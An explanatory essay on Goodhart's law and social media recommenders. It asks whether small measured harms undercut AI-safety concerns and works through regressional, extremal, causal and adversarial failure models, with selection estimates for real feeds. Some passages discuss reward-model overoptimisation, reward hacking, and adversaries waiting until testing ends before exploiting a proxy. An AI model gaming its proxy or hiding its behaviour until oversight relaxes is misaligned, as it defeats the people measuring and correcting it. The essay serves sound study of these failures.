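# Do small recommender harms count against Goodhart's law? Weak optimisation, measured effects and extrapolation

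## Goodhart's law, recommender systems and the dispute over small harms

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people later applied it to education, management and artificial intelligence. Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, often illustrate the law with social media feeds. A recommender system, the software behind a feed, picks the few items a user will see from a large stock. On most platforms, it ranks posts by how likely the user is to click, share, reply to or keep watching them.

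Critics hold that this way of ranking has made people angrier, more distracted and more divided. Yet researchers who change people's feeds in field experiments often find modest effects on these outcomes, or none they can detect. Recommender systems are a famous example of Goodhart's law, so small harms might mean that people have overstated the law. They might also be just what the law implies for a system that optimises weakly.

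### From Goodhart's remark to the Goodhart thesis

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank chose the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting the money in an economy) whose past relationship with national income, and so with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart allowed that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had no deeper analysis behind it.

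The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions concern the link between a measure and something else, and neither implies that the other thing gets worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the terms more exactly. The goal is what the person or body using the measure wants. The proxy is the measurable quantity they optimise instead, because they know too little about the goal to act on it directly. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the two to collapse, and its importance depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. Below, optimisation pressure means how far a process moves outcomes towards high values of the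 proxy, compared with what would have happened without it.

A diner who wants a good meal might choose restaurants by their online ratings. The top-rated of ten restaurants will usually serve a better meal than one picked at random, but not quite as good as its rating suggests, because it has probably had some lucky reviews as well as a good kitchen. This is a shortfall, since the diner still gains, but less than the rating suggested. If some restaurants start offering a free dessert for every five-star review, and pay for the desserts by buying cheaper ingredients, the top-rated one may serve a worse meal than one picked at random. This is a decline, in which the goal (a good meal) suffers as the proxy (the rating) rises, and only a decline is harm in the strict sense.

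*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, similarly distinguishes cases where further optimisation of a proxy stays useful, becomes useless or becomes harmful. Which case holds depends on how the proxy's errors behave at the extremes. AI-safety writers usually have the harmful case in mind. They claim that optimising a proxy harder makes it diverge further from the goal, and that this eventually does harm. This claim, which can be called the Goodhart thesis, goes well beyond what Goodhart said in Sydney.

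### What a feed does

Arvind Narayanan writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. First, a fast and fairly crude filter cuts everything available down to a few hundred candidate posts, because users will not wait while a slower program examines millions.

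A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, mainly from records of what people have watched, liked or skipped. In effect, it works out how similar users treated similar posts. The system turns these estimates into a score, which on YouTube is the expected watch time. Facebook's 2018 formula, "meaningful social interactions", multiplied the predicted probability of each kind of response, such as a like or a comment, by a weight that engineers had set by hand. It then added up the results and adjusted the total for how closely the user was connected to the poster.

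Finally, the system sorts the posts by score, makes some corrections, such as stopping one prolific friend from filling the screen, and shows them to the user. It uses what the user does next as data for later predictions.

Platforms want advertising revenue, users who keep coming back, and perhaps some civic good. These aims can't guide the choice of which of three hundred posts to show someone, because no one can trace the effect of that one choice on whether she still uses the service next year. Platforms use engagement instead because it gives them feedback on every post. Engineers know that it is a stand-in, and they sometimes replace one measure of it with another. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to watch time because clickbait thumbnails had spread.

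### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects and later developed them in a paper with Manheim. The mechanisms often occur together, but only some of them can do harm.

Regressional Goodhart arises because anyone who selects on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. The post at the top of a feed is there partly because the user will like it and partly because the recommender overestimated how much, so the user enjoys it a little less than the score implied. In the simplest model, where the error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the goal still rises on average as selection gets stronger. Regressional error can therefore explain why a feed disappoints, but a feed that leaves people worse off needs another explanation.

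This mechanism may not belong under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, objects that the mechanism does not feel like what the law was about, and that a definition that included it would be very broad. The objection has some merit, because if every shortfall counts as a Goodhart effect, the law holds for any imperfect measure and no experiment on feeds could provide evidence against it.

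In extremal Goodhart, strong selection reaches situations in which the usual link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary videos, people probably prefer the ones they watch for longer. But a system that pushed watch time far enough might end up with viewers who keep watching out of compulsion, and their extra minutes would no longer be a sign of enjoyment.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy but the goal does not change with it, because the two were correlated for another reason. For example, contented users open an app often, so a platform might send more notifications to get people to open it. Narayanan reports that in a long test at Facebook, more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

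In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit or corrupt the proxy for their own ends. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. The company cut that weight to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight on comments high, and starting a quarrel is a reliable way to get comments. Narayanan names Fox News as an outlet that did this, and quotes a former social media producer who recalled that staff would "intentionally post content that would be divisive". *CHASE* (2026) examines a collective version of the problem in search engines that generate their answers with AI, where a whole population of content repeatedly adapts to a ranking and the next ranking then selects from the adapted content.

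### How feeds became an example in AI safety

Feeds interest people worried about advanced AI because they are real systems with a written-down objective and billions of users, and that objective can be wrong without malice on anyone's part. Vendrov and Nixon made the case at length in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019). They described feeds as one of the most powerful optimisation processes in the world, aimed at metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about", and listed addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation among the results.

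They argued mainly that making feeds serve their users would be practice for making much more capable AI systems serve humanity. The two tasks share some technical problems, such as resisting manipulation by hostile outsiders and getting the most out of scarce human feedback. Work on feeds would test proposed solutions sooner and on real people.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the example to a wider audience the same year in his book *Human Compatible* and described a more alarming mechanism. A system that maximises clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell argued that people with extreme political views are more predictable, linked such algorithms to the resurgence of fascism, and asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. He later worked with Micah Carroll,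 Anca Dragan and others on a study of recommenders that shape preferences. The study includes a method for choosing algorithms that stay closer to how a user's preferences would develop naturally.

In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah reviewed their evidence of harm and said he was not convinced that there was a major problem, or that there wasn't one. A note added to the post in October 2021 conceded that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", though the main argument did not strongly depend on it.

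A Netflix engineer who joined the discussion was puzzled by the framing. The engineer thought users would surely prefer Netflix's recommendations to a random selection of titles, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. The engineer did not know how anyone would measure more than that. Another commenter was less sure that people would prefer recommendations to a random selection, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time.

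### Two readings of a small effect

On the sceptical reading, small harms show that the thesis is overblown. Feeds should be close to the ideal case for it, because the proxy is crude, companies have optimised it for years, and their revenue gives them a reason to ignore the side effects. If researchers still struggle to find damage in large experiments, proxies may hold up better under optimisation than AI-safety writers suppose. One plausible reason is that many things people value rise and fall together, so it is hard to raise one a long way while the rest fall. Companies also notice when a proxy goes bad and change it, as YouTube did.

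On the rival reading, a weak optimiser should produce only small harms. A feed chooses among a few hundred posts that other people have written, rather than composing whatever would hold a given user longest. The strongest versions of the thesis concern far more powerful optimisation. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that most current plans for making AI serve human values would probably fail once optimisation pressure became extreme. Its author recognises that people who expect a slow approach to superhuman AI count on noticing deviations along the way and correcting them. On the rival reading, feeds are still at the stage where correction works.

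Anyone who introduced feeds as one of the world's most powerful optimisation processes, and calls them weak optimisers once the results are in, needs to explain the change. A fair explanation is that thousands of engineers and a great deal of computing power show how much effort goes into feeds, while optimisation pressure is how far outcomes actually move. But that movement has to be estimated without looking at the harms. Otherwise no finding could count against the thesis, because large harms would be taken to confirm the law and small ones to show that the pressure was low.

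A small effect per person can still add up to a large one across all users. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend about 100 million person-years a year on the big platforms. They then assumed that well-being during those hours is 1 per cent lower than it would be with aligned recommenders, which implies an annual loss of a million quality-adjusted life years (each equal to one year in full health). The 1 per cent is a guess, and it compares current feeds with better ones, so users could still be better off than they would be with no recommender at all.

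### Whose goal

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect in terms of the goal "which the optimizer intends". For a feed, the optimiser is the platform, so the most direct test of the law would be whether pursuing engagement leaves the company with less of what it wants engagement to bring. Facebook's notification experiment is such a test. The Netflix engineer made the related point that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, regardless of hours viewed, so its interests should match its customers' as long as people pay for what they want.

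What users want is itself in dispute. The same engineer observed that people say they prefer uplifting documentaries but watch reality crime shows. If the standard is their considered values, there is evidence that feeds depart from it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which the algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when people set their own weights on a list of basic values, the resulting feeds differ substantially from engagement-driven ones. These results concern what feeds show and do not establish that users end up worse off.

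Much of the public argument is about affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Whether amplification by feeds adds to polarization offline is "hotly contested", according to The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other, research shows*. Platforms did not adopt engagement as a stand-in for political harmony, and few users open an app in search of it, so if ranking does increase polarization, that is a side effect. An experiment that finds no such increase therefore tests Goodhart's law only indirectly, and does not show how well engagement tracks what platforms or users wanted.

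The interests can also conflict outright. Facebook once trained a model on user surveys to recognise posts that were "bad for the world", and found that such posts were more common among those with the widest reach. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. Society lost something by that decision, but the engagement figures were still a good guide for a company that wanted people to open the app.

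To weigh the small harms, one must first work out what Goodhart's law implies under weak optimisation, then estimate how hard feeds optimise, and then check whose goal each experiment measured. The harder questions are how far small effects count against the law, whether the proxy and the goal diverge more as optimisation pressure rises, and how much of the answer applies to stronger systems.

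## Working out what Goodhart's law predicts under weak optimisation

Goodhart's law, as worded, doesn't imply how large an effect a given amount of optimisation should have. To predict the size, one has to specify how the proxy relates to the goal and then work out what happens as selection becomes stricter.

### The normal model

Suppose each post has a goal value G, such as how much a particular user would enjoy it, and a proxy score M equal to G plus an error. Manheim and Garrabrant use this as their simple model of regressional Goodhart, with a normally distributed error. Suppose also that G is normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has mean 0 and variance v and is independent of G, so good and bad posts are equally likely to score too high.

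Variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 1 + v. The correlation between M and G, r, works out at 1/√(1 + v). That makes r² equal to 1/(1 + v), which is the fraction of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between posts. When both quantities are normal, the average G among posts with a given score rises in a straight line with the score, and the slope of the line is again 1/(1 + v). In symbols:

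E[G | M] = r² × M

Here E[G | M] is the average goal value of posts that score M. Anyone who treats the score as the goal value expects a gain of M over an average post but gets only r²M. The shortfall is (1 − r²)M, a constant fraction of M.

For a fairly good proxy with r = 0.7, r² is 0.49, so the user gets slightly less than half of the score. A simple way to vary optimisation pressure is best-of-n selection, in which the system draws n posts at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected best draw from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for 1,000,000. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a short formula, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, that matches these values to within 0.01. Scores have a standard deviation of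 1/r, so dividing these values by 0.7 gives the winning post's expected score, and multiplying them by 0.7 gives its expected goal value.

| Candidates | Promised gain (M) | Actual gain (G) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.63 | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.94 | 3.40 | 3.54 |

At low pressure the shortfall is small in absolute terms, but it is 51 per cent of the promised gain in every row. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares Goodhart's law with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, describes the law in this model as a constraint on a ratio. For large n, the genuine gain and the waste both grow very slowly, in proportion to √(2 ln n). Going from ten candidates to a million multiplies each by only a little over three. Because the ratio is fixed, someone who could measure enjoyment and compare it with the scores could detect the ratio as well in a weakly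 optimised feed as in a strongly optimised one.

The goal value itself never falls in this model. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference page on AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high goal value when the two are correlated normal variables.

The shortfall is an error in the forecast, not a harm. If engineers multiplied every score by 0.49, the forecasts would be right on average, but the posts would stay in the same order and users would see no change. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, presents this kind of correction (a Bayes estimate) as the natural remedy for regressional Goodhart. It adds that the correction is often too hard to compute and works only if its assumptions are close enough to the truth.

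### What the first step of selection does

Few real proxies fit the normal model, but one result about weak optimisation holds without its assumptions. Suppose we draw two posts at random and show the user the one with the higher score. Compared with showing a random post, this changes the expected goal value by half the average difference in goal value between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring posts. So the expected goal value rises whenever the higher-scoring post is better on average, however the proxy's errors are distributed.

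A company is unlikely to adopt a proxy that fails this test for its own goal, so weak optimisation should bring a small gain in that goal. This complicates the view that a weak optimiser should be expected to produce small harms, because weak optimisation can explain why a harm is small but not why it occurs.

The effect may be different for goals that the company did not have in mind. Suppose a post's engagement score has a correlation of −0.1 with how much the post promotes goodwill between political opponents. If both are normally distributed, showing people the post with the highest engagement score out of 300 lowers the average goodwill value of the posts they see by about 0.29 standard deviations. That could be a real harm, but it is not a Goodhart effect as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, because no relationship has collapsed and the correlation is still slightly negative, as it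 was before anyone optimised.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways performance on the true goal can change as selection becomes stricter. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Under weak selection, the first two cases look the same because performance is rising in both.

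### Heavy-tailed error

Whether an early gain lasts depends partly on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They are vanishingly rare if the error is light-tailed, as a normal error is, but merely uncommon if it is heavy-tailed. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, considered a heavy-tailed error that is independent of the goal. In that case, as the minimum proxy score required for selection rises, the average goal value of the selected options first rises and then falls back to where it started.

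This is because the most likely way for a post to get a very high score depends on the tails of the distributions. Normal distributions thin out so quickly that fewer than 1 per cent of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are at least 5 above it. A very high score therefore usually combines a fairly large G with a fairly large error, because an extreme value of either one alone would be much rarer. With heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two large ones. If the error has the heavier tail, nearly all the top scores come from extreme errors, and the posts that receive them are no better than average.

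In an invented example, choosing from more candidates first raises the winner's expected goal value and then lowers it. Each post's score equals its goal value exactly, except that one post in a thousand, regardless of its quality, has a fault that adds a random amount of up to a million to its score. With 10 candidates, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has the fault, and the winner's expected goal value is 1.52. With 100 candidates, it is 2.27. With 1,000, a faulty post wins 63 per cent of the time, and the expected value drops to 1.19. With 10,000, a faulty post almost always wins, so the expected value is close to 0, the same as for a random choice. An engineer who had tried only 10 and then 100 candidates would have seen an improvement and had good reason to try more.

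*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the exact conditions. The goal returns to its starting level if the error is independent of it and subexponential (slightly stricter than heavy-tailed), and the goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. A goal with no upper limit grows without bound if the error is independent and its tail thins out faster than any exponential curve.

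Even with heavy tails, independent error cannot push the goal below its level without selection. A better post needs less error in its favour to score above any given threshold, so the posts that do cannot be worse on average than posts in general. Past the peak, stronger selection leaves users worse off than milder selection would, but an experiment comparing the optimised feed with a random one would at worst show no difference.

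A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where one began "isn't very bad", and added that a company might take the theorem as a licence to go full speed ahead. One author replied that the name echoed "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one. The team had assumed independence because they wanted to study regressional Goodhart, though this author thought extremal Goodhart was more important overall.

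Heavy tails also make it harder to tell weak optimisation from strong. A common measure is KL divergence, which describes how far optimisation has moved the distribution of outcomes from its starting point. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. If the goal has light tails on both sides, a small divergence can shift its average only slightly in either direction. For a standard normal goal, the shift is at most the square root of twice the divergence, so a divergence of 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) allows a shift of at most 0.1 standard deviations. This limit applies to good and bad proxies alike, so a small enough divergence guarantees a small effect whether or not the Goodhart thesis is true. However, divergence adds up over successive choices, so a feed that optimises weakly for each post may still have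 a strong influence over a year.

The limit does not hold for a heavy-tailed proxy. Kwa and colleagues prove that a system can raise the average proxy score arbitrarily high with almost no divergence by making enormous scores very slightly more common. A large rise in an engagement metric might therefore come from a change too slight to do users much good or harm.

### Weak and strong Goodhart

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take the top fraction of candidates by proxy score and calculate the correlation between proxy and goal within that group. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation falls to around zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong Goodhart when it becomes negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

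With normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak effect, because the correlation fades extremely slowly and the goal keeps rising. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises to a plateau.

Strong Goodhart appears when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed pattern common in networks and financial markets. The goal rises, drops sharply and ends at the level it would have had with no optimisation. A poor post needs a larger error than a good one to reach the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. Among the posts that get through, the worst therefore tend to have the highest scores.

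With log-normal errors, the goal rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, a pattern not among the four that Khalaf and colleagues list. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyse this case theoretically, and they warn that the numerical computation may be unreliable.

They also offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between goal and proxy is r, the fraction of candidates picked should be no smaller than √(1/r² − 1). That is roughly the top half for r = 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for r = 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

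These figures would rule out almost any practical use of a proxy, but the rule comes from a special case in which the goal has an upper limit and the error is small and follows a power law. At r = 0.7 the formula gives more than 100 per cent, which would rule out any selection, whereas in the normal model selecting harder on a proxy with that correlation keeps improving the goal indefinitely. The result changes again if the goal also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error's. In one example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed, harm began only at about the top one in four million, although the rule would have put the limit at one in 256. An engineer therefore cannot work out how hard it is safe to optimise from a correlation measured on ordinary posts alone.

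### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI-alignment researcher, found this assumption implausible in a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* People usually worry about Goodhart's law, Kosoy wrote, because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a sign of happy humans, but they would not be in a world where lifeless imitations of humans far outnumber real ones. An expert's judgement of a research proposal is ordinarily sound, but not if the proposal contains "superhumanly clever manipulation". Kosoy did not expect such errors to behave like independent random noise.

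Choosing the option with the highest estimate can cause harm even when every estimate is right on average, if worse options are also harder to estimate. Arbital gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. A person who takes the option with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten and lose about $17 on average, while a random choice would lose only $5. Someone who compared just two of the ten options, drawn at random, would lose about $3. A little selection therefore helps, as expected, but selecting from all ten does harm even though the optimisation is still weak. The same could happen with a recommender if the posts whose effects were hardest to predict were also the worst for users.

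Making a proxy more accurate does not always help. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is standard normal, and the proxy is exact for items more than 1 away from the mean. For the remaining, mediocre items, the proxy has a normal error with a variance of 4. If every item had that error, stronger selection would raise the average goal value of the selected items without limit. With the more accurate proxy, almost all the highest scores belong to mediocre items with large positive errors, so the average stops rising. The paper says it eventually reaches 0, but the correct value is 1, because the highest-scoring mediocre items are mostly near the top of the mediocre range. The conclusion still holds with this correction.

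If the goal and the error are jointly normal, dependence does less damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal have variance a and the error variance b, with covariance c. For high thresholds, the goal then rises with the proxy at a rate of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which equals the r² of the simple model when a = 1 and c = 0. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the rate is positive and the goal keeps improving even though the correlation within the selected group approaches zero, which they call benign Goodhart.

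The outcome is much worse in their second case, where the goal cannot go below zero, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors coincide with low goal values. Stricter selection on the proxy then drives the goal towards zero. Unexpectedly, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the thickness of the tail is not a reliable warning sign once the goal and the error are linked.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit, although at every level of the goal the errors average zero and have the same variance. The errors have the heaviest tails where the goal is worst, so the most extreme scores increasingly come from the worst outcomes. They also simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions shift what the user wants. They chose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure that underestimated this influence. Across all the versions,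 the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, when 56,539 was possible. Picking the best of 100,000 is fairly strong selection, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the result as compelling evidence about real platforms. The simulation does illustrate their complaint that engineers who test an algorithm on fixed data will miss any effect it has on its users.

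Dependence may also matter in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score an AI system's answers, and found tails that looked light. Light-tailed, independent error should never lower the goal, so they suspect that dependence explains the declines other researchers saw in experiments with such models.

Weak optimisation offers some protection even here. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower limit on the true gain without assuming independence. The limit starts from the gain in the proxy and subtracts a penalty of √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure than KL divergence of how far a system has moved from its starting behaviour. A reasonably well-correlated proxy therefore cannot do much damage while χ² is small, but there is no comparable guarantee once the system has moved a long way.

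### Why extremal failures can stay hidden

Kosoy's examples are cases of extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. People may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line when the relationship curves outside the range they observed. Or the relationship itself may change at some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, which abruptly changes the link between measured wind and damage.

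Weak selection may hardly ever reach the point where a proxy fails. Suppose that watch time is a perfect guide to enjoyment up to 4 standard deviations above the mean, and that videos beyond this keep people watching by compulsion and do 10 units of harm each. About one video in 30,000 is that extreme. A system that picks the video with the highest watch time out of 300 will show a harmful one roughly 1 per cent of the time, and its average gain will be about 2.7, close to the 2.9 it would achieve if no such videos existed. A system that picks from a million will show a harmful one practically every time, so its average result will be −10. Both systems use the same proxy, but data from the first would give almost no indication of the second's results.

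*Embedded Agency* argues in general terms that under weak optimisation it may be impossible to observe the proxy breaking down, and that stronger optimisation can then lead into a very different domain with little or no warning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result in which an AI agent pursuing a proxy improves on the status quo when it is tightly constrained but brings about catastrophe when it is capable enough.

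Weak selection can guarantee a limit on such damage. One way is to use a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction f of options instead of taking the very best. If the proxy overestimates ordinary options by at most c on average, it overestimates the quantilizer's choices by at most c/f on average, because at worst all the overestimates were for options in the top fraction. The limit is therefore 10c when choosing from the top tenth and 1,000c when choosing from the top thousandth. However, *Embedded Agency* observes that making f smaller will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once.

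An experiment that finds no harm under weak pressure therefore provides little evidence about extremal Goodhart. It can rule out a breaking point within the range the system regularly reaches. Beyond that range, we would expect the same finding whether or not a breaking point exists, so the finding should not raise anyone's confidence that there is one.

### Causal and adversarial effects at low pressure

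*Embedded Agency* holds that the four mechanisms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart. This rough ordering suits an AI system whose own search might produce something that works against its designers. It suits a feed less well, because people who want to exploit the ranking are there from the start.

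Causal Goodhart does not need strong pressure either. Someone who carries umbrellas to make it rain will fail however many they carry. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions, depending on whether the person in charge changes a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, changes something on the path from the goal to the proxy, or sets the proxy directly. A teacher who alters pupils' marks sets the proxy directly, and altering even one makes the marks less informative. Unlike regressional and extremal failures, causal failures can happen even if the person understands the system perfectly, because the action itself breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal.

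If an action raises the proxy without affecting the goal, none of the expected gain appears, however weak or strong the optimisation. If the action also has any downside, the result is a small decline. An extra notification that makes someone open an app without making them more contented wastes a little of their time, starting with the first one. This loss might be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise in outcome data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. If longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

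Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, find that a model that learns without accounting for causal structure can diverge from its true goal in several ways. The most familiar involves a hidden common cause, or confounder.

Adversarial effects depend on what other people stand to gain. *Embedded Agency* gives two reasons why they are hard to see at low levels of optimisation. Adversaries have a motive to wait until testing is over, and adversaries that arise from the system's own search will not appear until that search is powerful enough. Neither reason applies to a publisher who wants traffic from a feed that is already running. The publisher's reward depends on the total audience, so a slightly better rank across millions of feeds can be worth a great deal, even if each feed chooses among only a few hundred posts.

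In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's, an outside agent can hijack a platform's choice with "even weak selection" of its own. The platform's proxy is its goal plus some other factor X. The agent knows this and favours items that are high in X and also serve its own goal well. X and the agent's goal may be uncorrelated before the platform selects anything, but they are correlated among the items it selects. For example, an outlet might write divisive posts to attract comments. Even light selection can then leave users worse off, because the outlet has changed the stock of posts on offer.

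The table gives the predictions for a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal.

| Mechanism | Under weak pressure | Under strong pressure | Can it produce a decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional, normal independent error | Small gain in the goal, with a shortfall that is a fixed fraction of the promised gain | Larger gain, with the same fractional shortfall | No |
| Regressional, heavy-tailed independent error | Gain in the goal | Gain shrinks towards zero if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's | Yes, from the peak, but never below the level with no selection |
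| Error that depends on the goal | Gain at first, though it can turn into a loss early | Anything from continued gain to the worst possible outcome | Yes |
| Extremal | Gain in the goal, often with no sign of trouble | Sudden change once selection reaches unfamiliar conditions | Yes |
| Causal | Proxy rises without the goal, with a small loss if the action has costs | Wider gap between proxy and goal, and larger losses if the costs mount | Yes, if the action is costly or damages the goal |
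| Adversarial | Small or moderate loss possible, if outsiders profit from exploiting the proxy | Larger losses as more agents adapt or the system's own search finds ways to manipulate the proxy | Yes |

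## Estimating how hard a recommender optimises

Anyone who calls feeds weak or powerful optimisers needs evidence other than how much harm feeds do, or the argument is circular. They can look at how many posts a feed chooses among, how well it predicts what people will do, and how much more people engage with it than with a random or chronological feed.

### Counting the candidates

The simplest measure is the fraction of candidates that a feed shows, expressed in bits. Showing the top half takes one bit of selection, showing the top quarter takes two, and showing k posts out of n takes log₂(n/k). This equals the KL divergence between a random pick from the posts shown and a random pick from all the candidates. KL divergence is a limited common scale for different systems, though.

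An estimate of how hard a recommender optimises depends heavily on which pool of posts the count starts from. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan cites Instagram's statement that in 2016 its users saw 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds. A ranking that decides which 30 per cent they see applies 1.7 bits of optimisation, slightly less than choosing the best of four. Twitter engineers wrote in 2023 that each request drew the best 1,500 posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. Choosing 10 posts to show takes 7.2 bits if the count starts from those 1,500 and about 25 if it starts from a pool of 300 million.

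Since Twitter became X, it has published much of its code. *Phoenix*, the documentation for the model behind the feed, describes a first stage that cuts millions of posts to hundreds or thousands. A small demonstration version retrieves 200 of 537,000 posts about sport from a single six-hour period. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code X released in August 2026, the system selects 50 posts per request and shows 35, keeping the other 15 as spares in case later checks remove some.

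Kuaishou is a Chinese short-video app whose main feeds have 400 million daily users. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by a team of its engineers, describes a system that recommends from about a billion or more videos. The system generates 512 candidates for a request, and a second model then scores them.

| Choice | Bits |
|---|---|
| Instagram, 2016: 30 per cent of a followed feed | 1.7 |
| Twitter, 2023: 10 of 1,500 candidates | 7.2 |
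| Kuaishou, 2025: 1 of 512 generated candidates | 9.0 |
| X demonstration, 2026: 200 of 537,000 sports posts | 11.4 |
| The same stock, with 35 posts shown | 13.9 |
| Best of 60,000 | 15.9 |
| Twitter, 2023: 10 of 300 million posts | 24.8 |
| Kuaishou, 2025: 1 of a billion videos | 29.9 |

By raw selection, a feed need not be weaker than a laboratory experiment on overoptimisation. In their laboratory study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton selected the best of up to 60,000 answers, which is about 16 bits of selection. At the rate in X's demonstration, two days of sports posts would come to 4.3 million, and selecting 35 of those to show takes 16.9 bits.

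Raw selection overstates the pressure, because much of it only removes posts that are easy to reject. If one post in 20 is in a language the user can read, discarding the rest takes 4.3 bits and doesn't push anyone towards compulsion or outrage. Heavy use also reduces selection, so a user who sees 350 posts instead of 35 lowers the figure by 3.3 bits.

How much optimisation an experiment tests also depends on its baseline. An experiment that replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one from the same accounts tests an amount much closer to Instagram's 1.7 bits than to Twitter's 25.

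### How much of the selection turns into pressure

Recommenders are poor at predicting whether a user will engage with any single post. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. *A Model-based Multi-Agent Personalized Short-Video Recommender System* (2024) compares several models on Kuaishou data. It measures accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a video the user responded to above one the user ignored, so guessing would get 0.5. The models scored 0.62 to 0.66 for clicks and 0.63 to 0.70 for likes.

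If the scores of clicked and unclicked videos follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 0.66 implies a correlation of at most about 0.3 between score and click. In the normal model, choosing the best of 60,000 posts (nearly 16 bits of selection) with a proxy that weak gains 1.28 standard deviations. A perfect predictor would gain as much by choosing the best of six (less than three bits).

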